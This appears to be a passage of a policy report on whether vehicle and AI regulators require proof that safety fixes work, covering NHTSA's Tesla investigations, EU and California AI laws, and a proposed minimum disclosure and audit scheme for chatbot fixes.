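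NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024, after cars with the Autopilot update crashed and the agency ran preliminary tests. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes. These show that such crashes could still happen after the update, but not whether they had become rarer, because the document doesn't give the number of crashes in a similar period before the update or the distance driven with Autopilot on.

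In a May 2024 letter to Tesla, NHTSA reported that, with the camera inside the car covered, its testers could not identify a difference in when driver warnings began before and after the update. This suggests that the remedy did little for drivers the camera could not see, but it does not show how the warnings changed for other drivers.

Tesla had also released updates outside the recall that seemed to address some of the same concerns. These updates are possible confounders, and NHTSA said it would consider why Tesla had left them out of the recall. The opening document sets no deadline for a decision.

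### An investigation that closed

In April 2026 NHTSA ended an investigation into Actually Smart Summon, a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with a phone. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency had reports of about 100 crashes among nearly 2.6 million vehicles. In most of them, the car hit a parked car, garage door or gate at low speed, and none caused an injury. Tesla had released a series of updates to help the cars detect obstacles and recognize when a camera was blocked.

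NHTSA closed the case because the crashes were rare and minor. It could have done so even if the updates had achieved nothing, so the closure doesn't show that they worked. An ineffective remedy would matter far more in the Autopilot query, which concerns a system with a record of deaths. A closed investigation is evidence that a fix worked only if the regulator compared the risk before and after the fix.

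The routine paperwork for a US vehicle recall does not require companies to show that the remedy worked. Companies describe the remedy and, in most cases, report how many vehicles have received it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration formally examines whether the remedy worked only if it opens an investigation. European drug regulators go further and expect companies to choose measures of success in advance.

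### What the law requires of AI developers

The main laws on chatbots and general-purpose models also ask more about whether a developer responded than about whether the response worked.

| Law or code | Who it covers | Does it require evidence that a fix worked? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Not for each fix |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of those models who sign it | Evidence that the overall risk is acceptable, but no before-and-after measure for each fix |
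| EU Digital Services Act | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | Yes, but with no standard measure |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models, with most duties limited to large companies | No, but large companies must describe how they assess their mitigations |

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office without undue delay. It does not require them to report later on whether a corrective measure reduced the risk. The European Commission can demand information and evaluate a model itself, so it could ask for such evidence in a particular case.

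The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It sets deadlines for first reporting a serious incident, such as 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer then has to send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. These reports cover the cause and the developer's response. The Code does not require a measured fall in the behaviour that caused the incident before it counts as resolved, so a company could consider the incident over once it has released a filter.

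Other parts of the Code are more demanding. Signatories monitor their models after release and must show that their safeguards withstand attacks. They also give independent evaluators access to the model versions with the fewest safeguards. This helps the evaluators judge the safeguards as a whole, but not whether a single later fix worked.

The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring proof that a remedy worked. Very large platforms must adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, pay for an independent audit every year, and publish the results. The Act also lets approved researchers request internal data to study the risks and assess how well the measures work. A researcher could use this right to ask for incident counts from before and after a fix.

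The Act, however, sets no standard measure of effectiveness. An auditor also has little to compare against if the platform recorded no baseline, as happened when X left Grok out of its risk reports. The Act covers services rather than models, so a chatbot built into a very large platform may fall within these rules, but a separate chatbot website is covered only if the Commission designates it as a very large platform or search engine.

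SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, concerns catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they judge whether their mitigations are adequate and how they use outside evaluators to assess them. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The incident report does not have to show that a fix worked. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that claims a fix worked without any basis could be breaking it. Most harms in the chatbot cases, such as bad advice to one person in distress, would fall below the law's threshold.

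### The minimum a developer should disclose

A developer can go beyond these duties. For an outsider to confirm that a fix worked, the developer needs to disclose at least:

1. The definition of a case, the unit and the threshold for success, in a dated document that it gave to an outside party before the fix.
2. The dates on which the fix reached each product and region, and the other changes it released during the periods compared.
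3. The number of cases, the number of items sampled and the total number of items they came from, for each period and level of severity.
4. The grader's version and its errors on human-labelled samples from both periods.
5. The share of harmless requests that the system refused before and after the fix.
6. The name of an independent auditor, what records the auditor could see and who paid.

For the medicines chatbot, the third item might be 100 dangerous conversations in a random sample of 200,000 from March's 4 million, and 40 in a sample of the same size from May's 4 million. A reader could calculate that the rate fell by 60%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 72%. The true fall may therefore have been smaller than the company's 50% target, which a reader couldn't tell from the claim "60% fewer dangerous answers" alone.

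A reader can check the arithmetic from these numbers, but the company could still have left out inconvenient conversations or labelled them wrongly. The auditor should draw the sample directly from the company's logs and have people relabel part of it. Suppose the auditor relabels 2,000 of the conversations that the company marked as harmless in May and finds no mistakes. Up to 0.15% of the conversations marked harmless could still be dangerous, or about 300 missed cases in the full sample, far more than the 40 the company reported. To rule out more than 40 missed cases, the auditor would have to relabel about 15,000 conversations and find no mistakes. Sampling the riskiest conversations more heavily, as Pinterest does, would reduce the number needed.

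Independence also depends on who can dismiss the auditor. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms choose and pay their own auditors, although the Act limits what other business the two can do together. An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this pressure by choosing the auditor and charging the company for the audit.

### Privacy, security and cost

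Publishing counts reveals little about users unless the counts are tiny. A count of one potentially fatal answer in a small country in a particular week might identify a person whose case was in the news, so the company should combine counts across countries or weeks. The audit intrudes more, because strangers have to read private conversations about people's health. Auditors can work on the company's computers, with names removed, and take away only the labels. The company could also restrict the audit to users who have agreed to share their data, but those users may not be typical. These privacy concerns don't justify withholding a total such as Waymo's number of incidents, which identifies no passenger. A company may have commercial reasons for keeping such a figure confidential, but then it cannot expect outsiders to accept its account of the trend.

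Security is a stronger reason to withhold the test requests themselves. A list of wordings that still get past a filter would help anyone trying to misuse the chatbot. The company can publish the success rate, give the wordings only to the auditor or a government institute, and release them once a later fix blocks them. Even the rates can help attackers if they show that one product is much easier to misuse than the others. In that case the company can publish a combined rate and give the breakdown to the regulator.

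The cost depends mostly on the number of human labels. At a minute each, 15,000 conversations would take 250 hours, or about six weeks of work for one person. A company with 4 million conversations a month about medicines alone can afford that for an important fix. A small developer that changes its filters every week probably cannot, so regulators could limit the duty to measure to large services, fixes made after serious incidents, and any fix a company publicly calls successful. A developer that cannot afford the measurement can still announce that the fix is in place, without claiming that it worked.
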